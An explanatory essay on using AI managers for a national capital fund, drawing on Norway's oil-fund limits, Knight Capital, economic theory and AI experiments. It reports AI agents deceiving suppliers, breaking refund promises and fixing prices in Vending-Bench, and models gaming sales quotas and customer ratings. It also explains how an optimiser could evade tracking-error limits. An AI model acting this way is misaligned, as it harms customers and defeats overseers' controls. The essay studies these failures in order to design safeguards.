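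Language models may make crowding worse because many investors can use the same one. Barton and colleagues studied memecoin agents that all ran on one model, Qwen3-235B. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Of the launch-day buyers who still held it when the researchers checked, 89 percent had lost money. The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks.

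### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States. Its failure involved ordinary software rather than AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described the failure in detail in an October 2013 order.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code that reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that needed it, and nobody checked the eighth.

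When the market opened on 1 August, the reused setting switched Power Peg back on at that server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the function kept sending new orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, and a rival took it over within a year.

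Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Staff had full authority to stop the program but took 45 minutes to do so, partly because they misunderstood the fault. Everyone could see that something was wrong at Knight, whereas the investment firm AXA Rosenberg had an error in its risk model for about two years before anyone noticed it.

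### AI running a business

Trading tests leave out much of what owners and directors deal with, such as suppliers, customers and prices. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a small test of this kind of work called Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing products and setting prices while people stocked the fridge. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

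Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better records of their costs had mostly stopped making weekly losses. Staff could still talk the system into bad deals. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures trading. Anthropic had added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but that agent approved far more requests to treat customers leniently than it refused.

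Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, and in its second version a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with roughly $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never sent it, gave suppliers false information, and, in a competitive version of the test, agreed on prices with rival operators.

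### What carries over to a national capital fund

Most of the gains in these studies would not carry over to a national capital fund, because they come from trading against other investors. A fund that owns a share *s* of the market can beat the market by one percentage point only if the other investors trail it by an average of *s*/(1 − *s*) points, which is nine points if the fund owns 90 percent. The other investors would soon run out of money or stop trading with the fund. Medallion's methods would therefore be of little use to it, as would the methods that earned most of the AI analyst's $17.1 million a quarter.

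Selling would be slow as well. If 0.4 percent of a company's shares changed hands each day, a fund that owned 60 percent of the company and limited its sales to 1 percent of daily trading would need 15,000 trading days, or about 60 years, to sell its stake. The fund would also already have the main benefit of robo-advisers, which is diversification.

Better analysis of companies could still help the fund decide which firms to finance and which directors to replace. There is little evidence on this because most of the studies measure success over weeks or months. Huang and You (2026) argue that if AI makes short-term information easier to process, fund managers have a reason to shift their attention away from long-term analysis. A national capital fund would need the long-term analysis more, because it could not sell its shares quickly when the next quarter's profits looked weak.

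The ability to follow rules probably carries over to managing a national fund. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30 percent cash in uncertain markets, one model's average share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and the effect appeared in all six comparisons. But written instructions aren't enough for dangerous decisions. Barton and colleagues found that agents that calculated how close they were to being wiped out took the same risks anyway. They recommend putting risk limits in the software that places orders, where the agent can't ignore them. They also found that agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose a cryptocurrency listed third as one listed fourth, just below the cut-off, so whoever designs what an AI manager sees could influence its decisions without changing the mandate.

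The failures of automated investing would carry over to a national capital fund more readily than the gains. A fund without debt would avoid the forced selling of August 2007, unless the government suddenly needed a large withdrawal. But the quantitative funds recovered partly because other investors were there to buy, and a national capital fund would have few investors outside it. If one AI manager made the same mistake about hundreds of companies, there might be no other owner with a different opinion to correct it. In a fund that traded little, an error like Knight's might consist of a faulty program voting against the directors of hundreds of companies in one morning.

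None of the trading tests involved voting on a merger or choosing a board, which would be much of a national capital fund's work. The tests in which AIs ran vending machines come closest, and the AIs' price-fixing is especially worrying for a fund that owns the competitors in most markets. An AI manager told only to maximise the fund's value could raise profits across an industry by discouraging the companies in it from competing, and the citizens who own the fund would pay the higher prices.

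## Controlling a manager through benchmarks and risk limits

Norway's parliament, the Storting, controls the country's oil fund without choosing any of its investments. It endorses a level of risk, which the finance ministry turns into a benchmark and a set of limits. The central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money as it thinks best within those constraints. An AI manager could work under the same kind of instructions. However, some of them depend on risk estimates that the manager makes itself, and others depend on the fund being a small owner.

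Finansdepartementet's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), 20 pages long as amended in November 2025, contains the finance ministry's instructions to Norges Bank. The bank should seek the highest possible return after costs, within the mandate's limits. It invests and votes its shares independently of the ministry. The bank's executive board delegates management of the fund to the chief executive of NBIM, the bank's investment arm, through a separate mandate. Important changes to the strategy go to the Storting, Norway's parliament, before they take effect, so that politicians have accepted the risks before a crash makes the strategy hard to stick to.

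### The benchmark

The benchmark is 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. The shares come from a global index, with some extra weight for Europe, and the bonds from governments and companies in developed countries. The split between shares and bonds matters more than any other decision about the fund, because shares usually earn more over time but can fall much further. In Finansdepartementet's *Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026), the ministry's annual report to the Storting, Norges Bank estimates that a repeat of the 2008–09 crash would cost the fund almost 30 percent of its value, or about NOK 6,300 billion. A manager that follows the benchmark closely can't avoid such a loss, and the ministry doesn't expect it to.

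Share and bond prices move differently, so the proportions drift. Suppose a fund has 70 in shares and 30 in bonds, and shares rise by 20 percent. Shares are now worth 84 out of 114, or 73.7 percent, and the fund must sell 4.2 worth of shares to get back to 70 percent. The ministry requires this rebalancing when the share portion of the benchmark ends a month more than two percentage points above or below 70 percent. At the end of 2025 it was 72.2 percent, just enough to trigger the rule. Rebalancing commits the fund to buying shares after they have fallen, when a frightened minister or manager might prefer to sell.

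Finansdepartementet reports that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from money the state paid in and from the return on the benchmark. The remaining 3 percent or so, NOK 640 billion, is what Norges Bank has added by departing from the benchmark. Political choices have therefore mattered far more than the manager's, partly because the ministry lets the manager depart from the benchmark only a little. A manager without that limit could have added or lost much more.

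### How far the manager may stray

The fund may own listed shares, tradable debt, unlisted property, unlisted renewable energy infrastructure, and shares in private companies whose boards intend to list them. It may not invest in Norway or Russia, or in crude oil producers. Norges Bank's executive board must approve every market and type of financial instrument before the fund uses it. A list of permitted assets suits an AI manager better than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody has to foresee every unsuitable asset it might buy.

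Within the permitted assets, the main control is a limit on expected tracking error, which Norges Bank must aim to keep at or below 1.25 percentage points. The fund was worth NOK 22,683 billion in June 2026, so 1.25 percent of it was about NOK 284 billion. This is one standard deviation, not a maximum loss. If excess returns follow a normal distribution around zero, a manager that uses the whole limit will trail the benchmark by more than NOK 284 billion in about one year out of six, and by more than twice that in about one out of 44. The limit also does not cap the fund's total losses, because the excess return would be zero even if the fund and the benchmark both lost half their value.

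Norges Bank uses less than a third of the risk limit. In 2022, the pensions magazine IPE reported that three academics whom the ministry had asked to review the fund wanted an investigation into why the bank left so much of the limit unused. They also wanted a clear target for the returns from active management.

The fund may own at most 10 percent of the voting shares in a company, with exceptions for property and renewable energy infrastructure companies, so it is a minority owner of almost every company it invests in. The ministry also requires Norges Bank's executive board to set limits on risks that, in its experience, tracking error captures poorly. These cover credit, borrowing, assets that are hard to sell, and how much the fund's holdings must overlap with the benchmark. Another limits "expected extreme deviation", which is roughly how far the fund might trail the benchmark in the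 worst year out of 40.

| Limit | Set by | Level | Fund at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected tracking error | Ministry | 1.25 points | 0.37 points |
| Voting shares in one company, with the exceptions above | Ministry | 10 percent | 9.7 percent in the largest case |
| High-yield bonds as a share of all bonds | Ministry | 5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Expected extreme deviation | Executive board | 3.75 points | 1.01 points |

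Norges Bank publishes its results and its use of the ministry's limits every six months, and meets the ministry at least once a quarter. If it changes how it calculates return or risk, it must explain why and publish figures under the old method for two more years. This makes it harder to make a poor record look better by changing the method.

After a breach, the bank must promptly work out how to get back within the limits at a reasonable cost, and tell the ministry if the breach is serious. It doesn't have to sell immediately, which is sensible because forced selling can make losses worse, as it did in August 2007. With an AI manager, though, the same system might both break a limit and propose how to correct the breach.

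### Where the limits leak

A model calculates expected tracking error as √(*d*ᵀΣ*d*). Here *d* is the set of differences between the fund's weights and the benchmark's, and Σ is a table of how much each asset's price varies and how closely the assets move together. Anyone with the list of holdings can check the weights, but Σ is an estimate that Norges Bank makes from the past three years of prices. The bank also chose the method, although the ministry had to approve it.

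Suppose two groups of shares each have a volatility of 20 percent a year, and their returns have had a correlation of 0.99 over the past three years. An AI manager moves 40 percent of the fund from one group to the other. The expected tracking error is 0.4 × √(2 × 0.2² × 0.01), or 1.13 percentage points, which is within Norway's limit. If the correlation then falls to 0.5, the tracking error becomes 8 points, more than six times the limit, although the manager hasn't made another trade.

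Rare losses are harder to catch. A fund could, for example, sell other investors insurance against a market crash, earning 0.1 percent of its value in a normal year but paying out 6 percent about once in 50 years. The trade loses money on average, yet it has an 82 percent chance of producing ten good years in a row. After three years without a crash, it would look riskless. Even calculated from the true odds, its tracking error would be only about 0.85 percentage points. The board's limit on extreme deviation is meant for losses like this, but Norges Bank calculates that risk from market data since 2007, and a once-in-50-years event had about a two-in-three chance of not occurring in that time.

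Human managers can make both trades, sometimes without understanding the danger. An optimiser is especially likely to find them because it maximises expected return per unit of measured risk, so it tends to choose assets whose risk the model has underestimated. The economist Richard Michaud called such programs "estimation-error maximizers" in 1989. A capable AI manager could search far more trades and would probably find more of these errors, even if it did not intend to evade the limits.

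Buying assets that seldom have a market price can also lower measured risk. Finansdepartementet warns that valuations of unlisted property change too smoothly, so the fund's risk may look lower than it is. The more unlisted assets the fund owns, the harder it is to judge whether the manager is adding risk.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is for someone other than the manager to calculate the risk. The Norwegian ministry checks the benchmark's return itself, but the tracking error figures in its report come from Norges Bank. The ministry could check those figures too, because it has the right to demand the bank's data and direct access to its analysis systems. A second calculation would catch mistakes in the first, but if both used the same three years of prices, they would probably miss the same dangers.

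The two trades above offer a simple test of this and other remedies. The thresholds here are only illustrations.

| Check | Moving 40 percent between similar shares | Selling crash insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error based on three calm years | Allows it | Allows it |
| Independent calculation from the same prices | Allows it | Allows it |
| At least 80 percent overlap with the benchmark | Blocks it, since overlap falls to 60 percent | Allows it |
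| Possible payouts of no more than 3 percent of the fund | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Stress test with a lower correlation and a crash | Blocks it | Blocks it |

An overseer can calculate overlap and possible payouts without a model of how prices behave. This makes the two measures hard to manipulate, but they are also crude. Norges Bank earns some of its excess return by choosing between classes of shares in the same company when their prices diverge. That low-risk swap can count the same way under an overlap limit as a large bet on one industry. The limit therefore has to leave room for such swaps, and an AI manager could use that room for riskier trades. At the end of 2025 the fund's shares overlapped with the benchmark by 87 percent.

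The stress test did best, but only because its design already included both dangers. A real stress test would cover only the disasters that someone had thought of. Overseers could improve it by keeping some scenarios secret, so that an AI manager couldn't fit its portfolio to them. A bad result on a secret scenario should lead to an investigation rather than count as a breach, because it would be unfair to hold the manager to a limit it wasn't told about.

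These checks work best together. Software outside the AI manager's control could enforce the simple limits before each trade, and an independent team could run its own risk model and stress tests. The team would still need people who could tell an odd but sensible position from a dangerous one.

### Reference portfolios

Norway's benchmark is used to measure performance, but it also largely determines what the fund owns. A reference portfolio is a simple, cheap mix of index investments that the fund could hold instead of employing a skilled manager. It leaves the manager more freedom than Norway's benchmark does. The manager may own very different investments as long as overall risk stays within agreed limits, but has to earn more than the reference portfolio to justify its costs.

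Canada's public pension investor adopted a reference portfolio in 2006, and the New Zealand Superannuation Fund adopted one in 2010. New Zealand's reference portfolio has consisted of about 80 percent shares and 20 percent bonds, but the fund has also owned forests, farms and infrastructure. The fund's board chooses the reference portfolio itself, whereas Norway's ministry sets the benchmark for Norges Bank.

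To buy a forest under this system, the manager sells a mix of shares and bonds that it considers as risky as the forest. The forest then has to earn more than that mix would have. But the manager can make the test easier by choosing a mix with fewer shares, since bonds usually return less.

Norway has handled property this way since 2017. Property has earned about NOK 200 billion less than the shares and bonds the fund sold to pay for it. During 2025 Norges Bank cut the proportion of shares in the funding mix for unlisted property from 39 to 14 percent. If shares return 6 percent a year and bonds 3 percent, this lowers the return that property has to beat from about 4.2 to 3.4 percent, so a building that earns 4 percent would now meet the benchmark when previously it would have fallen short.

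Norges Bank justified the change to the Ministry of Finance by saying that estimates of how closely property follows the stock market depend heavily on the data and method, and that the old proportion had probably been too high. The ministry nevertheless pointed out that the new benchmark will be easier to beat over time. The bank may well be right, but an AI manager shouldn't have the final say on a judgment that also affects how good its own results look.

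A reference portfolio would leave a national capital fund room to finance new firms, which would be discouraged if the manager had to follow a benchmark closely. But the public would have to trust the manager's risk estimates much more.

### Could an index rule replace the manager?

If 97 percent of the result comes from deposits and the benchmark, the public might not need an AI manager with discretion. The law could require the fund to hold every listed company in proportion to its market value. Ordinary software could follow the rule, and any auditor could compare the holdings with the index. Nobody would have to understand an AI system's reasoning, because there would be no investment judgments to make.

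Norway's results give this argument some support. Trond Døskeland and André Wattø Sjuve of the Norwegian School of Economics reviewed the fund's 1998–2024 record for the ministry. They found that Norges Bank beat the benchmark by an average of 0.27 percentage points a year before costs, but the result was not statistically significant, so it could have been luck. Language-model traders also showed no reliable advantage in the trials described in the previous section.

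The ministry still wants some active management. Index providers often change their lists, and a fund that copied every change would pay for a lot of unnecessary trading. Some securities in the indexes are also hard to buy. The evidence for this limited discretion is fairly good. Between 2013 and 2025, what Norges Bank calls market exposure, which includes careful index tracking and securities lending, added 0.18 percentage points a year. Choosing individual shares and bonds added 0.14 points, while property and broader bets on markets lost 0.12. Døskeland and Sjuve found that the gains from market exposure up to 2024 were statistically significant.

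The index rule has a bigger problem in a national capital fund, because it determines what to own but not what to do as an owner. The fund can't stay neutral by not voting, since that gives control of the company to somebody else. If the fund owns 60 percent of a company and never votes, anyone with slightly more than 20 percent can choose the directors, because that is a majority of the remaining 40 percent. Copying the way other shareholders vote has the same effect.

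Somebody also has to value companies that have no market price and decide which new firms to finance. An index includes a company only after others have financed it and listed it on an exchange, and few investors besides the fund might have the capital to do so. An index rule could therefore remove most of the discretion over buying and selling listed shares, but a person or an AI system would still have to make the decisions that matter most to the fund's companies.

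### Limits for a fund that owns nearly everything

Several of the limits on Norway's oil fund would not work for a national capital fund. The clearest example is the 10 percent cap on voting shares, which a national capital fund would by design exceed in almost every company. It would also have to drop the ban on domestic investments, although that ban spares the oil fund from voting on the future of Norwegian companies.

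The fund could rarely rebalance, because it would have so few other investors to trade with. Tracking error and overlap would also become poor controls, since the benchmark would consist mostly of the fund's own holdings. An AI manager could stay close to the benchmark while making terrible decisions about the companies.

Limits on borrowing, derivatives and possible payouts would still work, as would the list of permitted assets. Norway's Ministry of Finance requires an independent valuation of unlisted property and infrastructure at least once a year, and a national capital fund could extend this to its private companies. Norges Bank's board has to approve unlisted investments above amounts it sets. A similar rule could require human approval before an AI manager financed a very large project or refused money to an entire industry.

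The fund would also need limits on its ownership decisions, and Norway's limits on tracking error and overlap can't serve as a model for these. A legislature could cap the number of company boards that the AI manager may replace in a month without approval, and require separate software to enforce the cap before the fund submits any votes. A cap of five would limit the damage from a faulty program, though those five decisions could still be unwise.

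## What the manager of a whole economy should maximise

The Norwegian oil fund aims for the highest possible return within set risk limits, which makes sense for a fund that owns a small share of each company. A national capital fund would need a different aim, because the citizens who own it are also its companies' customers, workers and neighbours. An AI manager could increase the fund's value by having those companies overcharge the citizens.

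### Why small investors can agree on value

Suppose a company has two owners, one who wants to spend money now and another who is saving for old age. The company can invest $100 in a project that pays $121 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10 percent. The payoff is worth $110 today, so the project makes the owners $10 richer in total. Both owners want the project, because the saver can wait for the money and the spender can get money now by selling shares or borrowing against them.

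Economists call this result the Fisher separation theorem, after Irving Fisher. The manager only has to make the company as valuable as possible, and the owners decide what to do with the wealth. Kelsey and Milne (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, give three conditions for the theorem. The company must have no power over prices and must cause no externalities, which are costs or benefits to other people that nobody pays for. Financial markets must also be complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on money in every possible future.

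Real financial markets aren't complete. A company might plan to grow a crop that does well only in droughts, and if no other investment pays off in droughts, a farmer may value the company's shares more than a shopkeeper does. If the two disagree about the plan, no market price can settle it. In the 1970s economists looked for weaker conditions under which owners would still agree, and *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys the results.

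Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson showed in 1974 that owners agree on a company's plan if investors can already reproduce the returns from any plan it might choose by combining existing shares and other assets. Economists call this condition spanning. If drought insurance is on sale, for example, everybody can use its price to value the new crop. But Grossman and Stiglitz, in *Stockholder Unanimity in Making Production and Financial Decisions*, showed that spanning isn't enough when people trade shares, because a change of plan can move prices and affect owners differently. For owners to agree, the company also has to take prices as given.

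In 1979, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a rule for choosing between company plans that have no market price. Each owner puts a value on each plan, and the company chooses the plan with the highest weighted sum, Σ *δᵢvᵢ*(*y*), where *δᵢ* is the initial shareholding of owner *i* and *vᵢ*(*y*) is the value that owner puts on plan *y*. The owners accept the result if the winners can compensate the losers and if each owner believes the market would value the plan as they do. In a national capital fund with equal stakes, this rule would give every citizen's valuation the same weight, but the manager would need a way to learn those valuations.

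Hart (1979) reached a more general conclusion the same year in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*. He showed that if each company is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders will want the highest market value, though they may disagree about which plan achieves it. Zierhut and Hara think this result is narrower than it looks because it relies on strong assumptions, such as that each production plan leads to only one possible set of market prices.

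### When the owners are also the customers

A national capital fund would break most of these conditions. It would be so large that its companies would set most of the country's prices. Pollution from its factories could harm its farms and its owners. Citizens presumably couldn't sell their stakes, so someone who needed money now wouldn't benefit from a rise in the fund's value until the fund paid it out.

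The problem with prices is easiest to see in a single company. Suppose the fund wholly owns the only maker of some product, and all the customers are citizens. Demand is *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the number of units sold, and each unit costs 2 to make. Profit is (*P* − 2)*Q*, or (8 − *Q*)*Q*, which is highest when *Q* is 4. Most customers gain too, because they pay less than the product is worth to them. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and here it equals ½*Q*².

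| Pricing | Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Citizens' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| At cost | 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Pricing at cost eliminates the company's profit but leaves citizens 8 better off overall. An AI manager that maximised the fund's value would charge 6 and report a profit of 16, but the citizens who own the fund would lose 24 as customers.

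Kelsey and Milne derive a general formula for the markup wanted by a single owner who also buys the product: (*P* − *c*)/*P* = (1/*η*)(1 − *x*/*X*). Here *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of one more unit, *η* measures how strongly demand responds to price, and *x*/*X* is the owner's share of all purchases. An owner who buys everything wants no markup, and one who buys nothing wants the full monopoly markup. Farrell (1985) discussed the idea earlier in *Owner consumers and efficiency*.

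Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, consider this a minor problem for ordinary companies. They know of no case in which shareholders pushed a company to cut prices because they were also its customers. But the shareholders of a listed company usually buy only a tiny part of what it makes. Customers who depend heavily on a company have sometimes become owners to get lower prices. Kelsey and Milne cite the farmers' cooperatives that came to dominate grain elevators in the American Midwest in the early twentieth century, mainly in response to monopoly pricing by private firms.

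A majority of owners may oppose pricing at cost even when the total gains exceed the losses. Suppose four citizens own the company equally, but only one of them buys the product. When the price falls from 6 to 2, the buyer gains 20 and the others lose 4 each, so the change would be voted down three to one. The buyer could pay each of the others 5 and still be better off, but somebody would have to arrange the payments.

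The right price also depends on who the customers and other owners are. If all the customers were foreigners, citizens would do best at a price of 6. If private investors owned 10 percent of the company and all the customers were citizens, citizens would do best at a price of 1, which is below cost, because the private investors would bear a tenth of the loss. A mandate would need a rule against pricing below cost. It would also need to provide for fixed costs such as research, since a price of 2 covers only the cost of making each unit.

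Zierhut and Hara describe a special case closer to a national capital fund. If every consumer owns part of the company from the start, existing assets span its plans and winners can compensate losers, then the owners can agree on maximising profit as though the company had no influence on prices. In the example, such a company would expand until the price fell to 2, at eight units. In the 1930s, the economist Oskar Lange proposed a similar rule for state-owned factories. Friedrich Hayek objected that the authorities would have no good way to tell whether a factory's costs were as low as possible. His objection also applies to an AI manager, because a company that prices at cost makes no profit whether it is efficient or wasteful.

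### Five possible objectives

Financial value is fairly easy to measure, and it gives the manager a reason to keep costs down. Supporters of universal ownership want to keep those advantages while taking more of the economy into account. Their starting point is that an investor who owns a bit of everything also pays for the damage one company does to another. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces the idea to work by Robert Monks and Nell Minow in the 1990s.

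Suppose a chemical plant saves 10 by polluting a river, and the pollution costs nearby farms 15. An investor who owns only the plant gains from the pollution, but one who also owns the farms would stop it. IEEFA, an energy finance research institute, estimated that externalities from just five of the Norwegian oil fund's holdings lower its performance by about 0.36 percent, though it called the analysis a proof of concept.

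Gosling proposes two tests for such cases. Reducing the harm must credibly improve the investor's returns for the risk taken, and the investor must be able to make a difference. He doubts that the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C passes either test for today's investors. A national capital fund would do better on the second test at home because it could order its companies to pollute less, though it could not order foreign companies to cut their emissions. It would also remove a problem that the legal scholar Madison Condon raises in ECGI's *The Battle for Investor Influence*, that no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing companies.

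However, universal ownership fails in the pricing example because a universal owner still considers only money. If the chemical plant made pensioners ill without costing any company money, a universal owner would have no financial reason to object. Common ownership can also discourage competition. Hart and Zingales cite a study that found US airline tickets to be 3 to 7 percent more expensive because the airlines had shareholders in common, though other researchers dispute the finding.

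Hart and Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that managers should serve everything their shareholders care about. Their later paper gives an example based on Costco, an American retailer that sells chicken from birds raised with antibiotics. Suppose giving up antibiotics would cost the company 120 but benefit public health by 180. With three equal shareholders, each loses 40. A shareholder who gives other people's welfare a weight of *λ* votes for the change if −40 + *λ*(180 − 80) is positive, where 80 is the other two shareholders' loss. This requires *λ* to be more than 0.4. With 100 shareholders, each loses only 1.2, and *λ* need only be more than about 0.02. In a fund with millions of owners, almost any concern for others would be enough.

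Voting therefore works well in this example, provided that people know the costs and benefits, but they may disagree about them. Hart and Zingales mention an abortion pill, whose wider use some shareholders would consider a large benefit and others a large harm. Citizens also don't have time to vote on thousands of companies. Hart and Zingales suggest that investors choose among detailed voting guidelines, a little like party platforms. A national capital fund could offer its citizens the same choice. An AI manager could apply the guidelines, but it might also supply the figures people use to choose among them.

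The economist Milton Friedman thought companies should stick to making money and let shareholders support good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales answer that shareholders can replace a company's charitable donation much more easily than they can clean up its plastic waste. They accept that owners could still agree on maximising value if the government taxed every harm at the right rate. A state with a national capital fund could try to set such taxes, but if it relied on the fund's profits, it would have a reason to keep them low.

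A stable dividend is the easiest aim for citizens to check, and Alaskans might welcome one, since their dividend has fallen by more than 60 percent since 2022. But an AI manager could keep a dividend steady for years by overcharging customers, neglecting maintenance or selling assets. How the fund pays out its profits matters too. *Pricing and Price Regulation in a Customer-Owned Monopoly* (Doni and Mori, 2014) finds that the profit-sharing rule is a key influence on the price. If the company in the example charged 6 and returned 4 for every unit bought, customers would pay a net price of 2. An equal dividend for everybody wouldn't lower the net price of each unit, because buying more wouldn't increase anyone's dividend.

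The last possibility is to add up several goals, each with its own weight. In the pricing example, the manager could maximise profit plus *w* times consumer surplus, which gives *Q* = 8/(2 − *w*). With a weight of 1, the price is 2. With a weight of 1.2, the price is zero and the company loses 20. Citizens' total gain falls only from 32 to 30, but the fund has to cover the loss of 20. A real objective would have many more weights, for goals like jobs, safety and clean air, and most of these goals have no obvious unit of measurement.

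| Objective | Price in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Financial value | 6 | Treats higher prices for citizens as a gain |
| Universal ownership | 6 | Ignores harm that does not reduce profits |
| Shareholder welfare | 2, if winners compensate losers | Citizens may disagree about benefits and harms |
| Stable dividend | 6, if profits pay for it | Can hide neglect and asset sales |
| Weighted social objective | 2, with equal weights | Depends heavily on who sets the weights |

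Shareholder welfare best describes the fund's purpose, but it is too vague to serve as an instruction. A legislature would have to turn it into something closer to a weighted objective, which means deciding whose welfare counts and how much.

### Future generations and disagreement among the living

Future citizens will own the fund too, but they can't vote on it now. Economists usually compare gains at different dates with a discount rate, and a standard formula for it is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. *ρ* is how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

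Suppose growth is 1.5 percent and *θ* is 1. If *ρ* is zero, $100 in 50 years is worth nearly $48 today, but if *ρ* is 2 percent, only about $18. Frank Ramsey, whose work in 1928 led to this formula, thought it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less simply because they come later. Others defend a positive *ρ* because future people might not exist, or because treating all generations equally could require huge sacrifices from people today. The growth forecast also matters. If automation raised growth to 5 percent, the $100 would be worth about $9 even with *ρ* at zero, because future citizens would be so much richer. An AI manager that made the forecast could therefore justify spending much more or much less now.

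A simpler rule is to preserve the fund's value per citizen after inflation. If investments return 4 percent after inflation and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the fund can pay out about 3 percent of its value each year. Officials could check whether the rule is being met without debating *ρ*. But the rule protects only what the fund owns, so the fund could keep its value per citizen while the country becomes more polluted.

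People alive today also disagree, and there may be no consistent way to combine their wishes. Suppose three groups of equal size rank lower prices, higher dividends and cleaner air as follows:

- Group A: prices, dividends, air
- Group B: dividends, air, prices
- Group C: air, prices, dividends

One majority prefers prices to dividends, another prefers dividends to air, and yet another prefers air to prices. Whichever of the three the fund chooses, most people would prefer one of the others. If people vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Air wins if the first vote is between prices and dividends, while prices win if it is between dividends and air.

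Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these requirements at once:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever people prefer.
- It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
- It compares two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- It doesn't simply follow one person's preferences.

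Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so a collective decision could still be reasonable if the method also measured how strongly people feel. Willingness to pay is one such measure, but it gives more weight to the rich, and people may exaggerate it if they expect compensation. If an AI manager worked out "what citizens want" from their rankings alone, its method would break at least one of the theorem's requirements, however intelligent the AI was. A legislature should therefore choose the method and the order of any votes.

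### What strong optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Any objective that a legislature writes will leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that relentlessly pursues an objective containing only some of the features of the world that people care about. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the AI can improve the features in its objective only by taking resources from the others. If it settles on a final result, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level.

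The paper's example is a system that recommends online content, but similar arithmetic applies to a fund. Suppose citizens care equally about profits, steady dividends, safe workplaces and clean air. Each has a score that cannot fall below zero, and scarce resources limit the sum of the squared scores to 100. The best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. An AI manager that considers only profits and dividends will raise both to about 7.1 and let safety and clean air fall to zero. The total for the two it considers rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total for all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

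Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected feature must be able to get bad enough. An AI that starts from a badly run economy may do a lot of good before the damage comes, so early success would be weak evidence that the objective is safe.

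Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, an AI with the right intermediate capability produces valuable results, and a sufficiently capable AI tends to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that most known cases of AIs exploiting their objectives have been harmless. Their model also assumes that the AI finds the best possible policy for its objective, which no real system can do for a whole economy.

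Employers have long had a similar problem with people, because no employment contract covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective to such a contract. A human manager whose contract mentions only profit still knows that dumping waste in a river is wrong, and law and custom fill many of the contract's other gaps. They want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. Such an AI would help with obvious omissions in a national capital fund's objective, but custom gives little guidance on how much monopoly profit a fund should take from its own owners.

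### Do real models exploit their objectives?

Specification gaming is when an AI satisfies the wording of its objective but not the purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for it in eight settings. In one, a model had to record sales on the last day of the quarter. There were too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it could reach the quota by claiming another person's sale or accepting one with too large a discount. In another, the model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its service, but could improve its ratings by sending the link less often to angry customers.

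Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, and found that gaming was between 32 and 170 percent more common afterwards. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced gaming but didn't end it. Most of the models were from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

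Other tests support the same conclusion. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a result from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes puzzles with a visible score and a hidden safety score. Leading models often got a high visible score but a low safety score. In one puzzle a model seemed safe only because it had misunderstood the situation, so a good record in trials may sometimes be an accident. Smaller models that were trained further settled on a rewarding strategy before they had come across the safe one.

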